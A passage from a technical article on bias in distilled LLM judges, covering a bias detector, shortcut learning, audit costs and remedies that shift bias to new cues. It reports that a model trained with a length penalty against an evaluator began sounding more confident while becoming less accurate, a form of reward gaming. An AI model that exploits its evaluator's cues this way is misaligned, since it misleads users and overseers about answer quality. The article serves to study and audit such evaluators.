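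The detector is itself a distilled evaluator. Yang and colleagues altered answers to introduce four cues: length, order, a false claim about majority opinion, and emotional tone. They called a verdict biased if the judge had been right before the change and wrong after it. A larger reasoning model then explained why each verdict was or wasn't biased, and they kept the explanations that reached the correct conclusion. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,670 of these explanations.

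A version of the detector trained on the labels alone learned a shortcut. It did well on ordinary test items, but its accuracy fell to zero on mathematics problems in which the longer answer was always correct. It had apparently learned to treat a verdict for the longer answer as biased. The detector that learned from explanations stayed accurate on these problems, and also on pairs where the majority opinion was always right. A developer who adds a detector therefore also has to test it for shortcuts.

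The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight general judges by an average of 18.5 points across three of the cues. Most of the gain came from the length test, where accuracy rose by 37.2 points. That test is artificial because it pairs the correct answer to a school mathematics problem, cut to its final number (about two tokens), with a wrong solution of about 139 tokens. For answer order, Yang and colleagues looked mainly at consistency, which rose by 7.2 points.

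Removing bias can't explain all of that gain. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the shortened answers rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but it was right on both the original and the shortened version of a pair only 44.0% of the time. It can therefore have been right on at most

44 + 100 − 92 = 52%

of the original pairs. Undoing the effect of the shortening would bring it back to about 52%, so the other 40 points must have another source. The detector may simply have solved the problems and passed on the answer. Its success when the longer answer was correct fits this explanation better than a preference for short answers.

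A detector that works this way is a second judge, so it will help less when it can't solve the task itself. On two outside benchmarks, LLMBar and JudgeBench, the same detector raised the judges' average accuracy by only 1.0 to 2.1 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 4.6 to 11.1 points.

The 8-billion-parameter detector adds about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent per item, which is slow compared with a student that answers in a single pass. A score-only student also can't use the detector's analysis to revise its verdict, so the developer could use the detector only to flag doubtful verdicts. The largest detector classified 82.8% of verdicts correctly on a test set in which half were biased. If it were equally accurate on biased and unbiased verdicts, and 13% of verdicts were biased, it would flag about 26% of all verdicts, and 58% of those flags would be wrong.

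### Keeping the panel for some items

The developer can also keep sending some items to the panel after deployment. Suppose, to take invented prices, that a panel verdict costs $5 and a student verdict costs 1 cent. For 100,000 items, the costs are:

| Who judges | Cost |
|---|---|
| Panel only | $500,000 |
| Student only | $1,000 |
| Student, with the panel auditing 1% | $6,000 |

At $5 per verdict, the audit's 1,000 panel verdicts cost $5,000. Sending the panel every verdict that the detector in the previous example flagged would cost about $129,000. That price per verdict suits a panel of expensive models with tools. If the panel cost about 6 cents per verdict, like the jury in *Reasoning Jury*, it could judge everything for about $6,200, and the main reasons to use a student would be speed and fewer model calls.

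Half of the audit could be a random sample, which estimates overall agreement without bias. If the student agrees with the panel on 90% of 500 random items, the margin of error is about 2.6 points. But a random sample can easily miss a problem in a small part of the data. Suppose 2,000 of the items concern a new subject, on which agreement is 60%. The sample would include about ten of them, and they would lower overall agreement by just 0.6 points.

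The other half should go to items where a shortcut is most likely to go unnoticed. These are items on a new subject for which the student and a restricted-input predictor, such as one that is given only length, confidently give the same verdict. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to the panel would never select them. If 1,200 of the 2,000 new items fit this description, the panel could judge 500 of them and measure agreement to within about 4 points.

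The two samples should be analyzed separately. Agreement is 90% in one and 60% in the other, so pooling them would suggest overall agreement of 75%, although the student agrees with the panel on about 90% of all items. If the targeted sample shows a problem, the panel could judge the remaining 700 items in that group for $3,500. The roughly 200 disagreements already found would also be useful training data, because the cue conflicts with the panel's verdict in all of them.

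Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of audit on a distilled judge. The nearest support is a proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* about evaluators whose scores serve as the reward for training another model. Removing one bias from such an evaluator can lead to better answers, a new bias or an overcorrection, depending on which model then trains on its scores. A fixed test set can give identical results in all three cases, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Examining the trained model's answers can distinguish these cases, which is a reason to audit current items instead of rerunning an old test.

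People should read some of the audited items too, in case the panel shares the student's flaws.

### Removing a cue that is partly real evidence

Any remedy that suppresses a cue also removes whatever real information the cue carries. In the worked example, ignoring length lowers agreement as much when longer answers keep winning as it raises agreement when that pattern fully reverses. It therefore raises average agreement only if more than half of future items come from the reversed condition.

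Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for lists show the drawback in practice, as do the evaluators that seemed overcorrected for length in Fein and colleagues' tests. When evaluators picked the best of several answers, the length adjustment tested in *Reward Bias Substitution* improved results on general instructions for two evaluators and worsened them for two others. On school mathematics, it lowered one evaluator's accuracy by 3.6 points.

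PRISM is riskier because it includes GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity among its shortcut features. Penalising any correlation with helpfulness discourages the evaluator from rewarding something people want. PRISM still scores well on RewardBench compared with other methods, perhaps because the penalty is weak, so the harm remains hypothetical. It would be safer to measure how often the student and the panel prefer the response with each cue on matched pairs, and to correct only the difference between them.

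### When another cue takes over

Suppose the developer removes length from the worked example, but the answer with headings still wins 70% of the pairs that the student can't check. Choosing the answer with headings now gives the lowest loss, and the student agrees with the panel on

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%

of familiar pairs. A test for length would show that the remedy had worked.

*Reward Bias Substitution* found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. It trained Llama-3.2-3B on an evaluator's scores minus a penalty for each token in the answer, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths. Going from no penalty to the strongest one shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence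 and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

The proposed explanation is that hedging takes extra words and evaluators already mark it down, so a length penalty further rewards sounding certain. This is plausible, but the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain part of that fall. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and flattery didn't change significantly, so the length penalty doesn't affect every other cue.

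Most published remedies haven't been tested well enough to rule out this kind of shift. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews 30 of them and finds that none has been shown to remove a bias without causing another problem. With five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the answers of models trained with them, but their tests didn't track enough other cues. Tests of the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the trained models' answers.

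There is some evidence that training on pairs for several cues at once can reduce an evaluator's reliance on them. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, their evaluators relied less on length, jargon and vagueness, and general quality did not drop. But this covers only the cues they named, so after applying any remedy, the developer should repeat the search for unknown cues as well as the matched-pair tests. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* sorts 12 known biases into four categories, which could serve as a checklist. Its measure includes only verdicts that were correct before the cue was added, so that ordinary mistakes aren't counted as bias.
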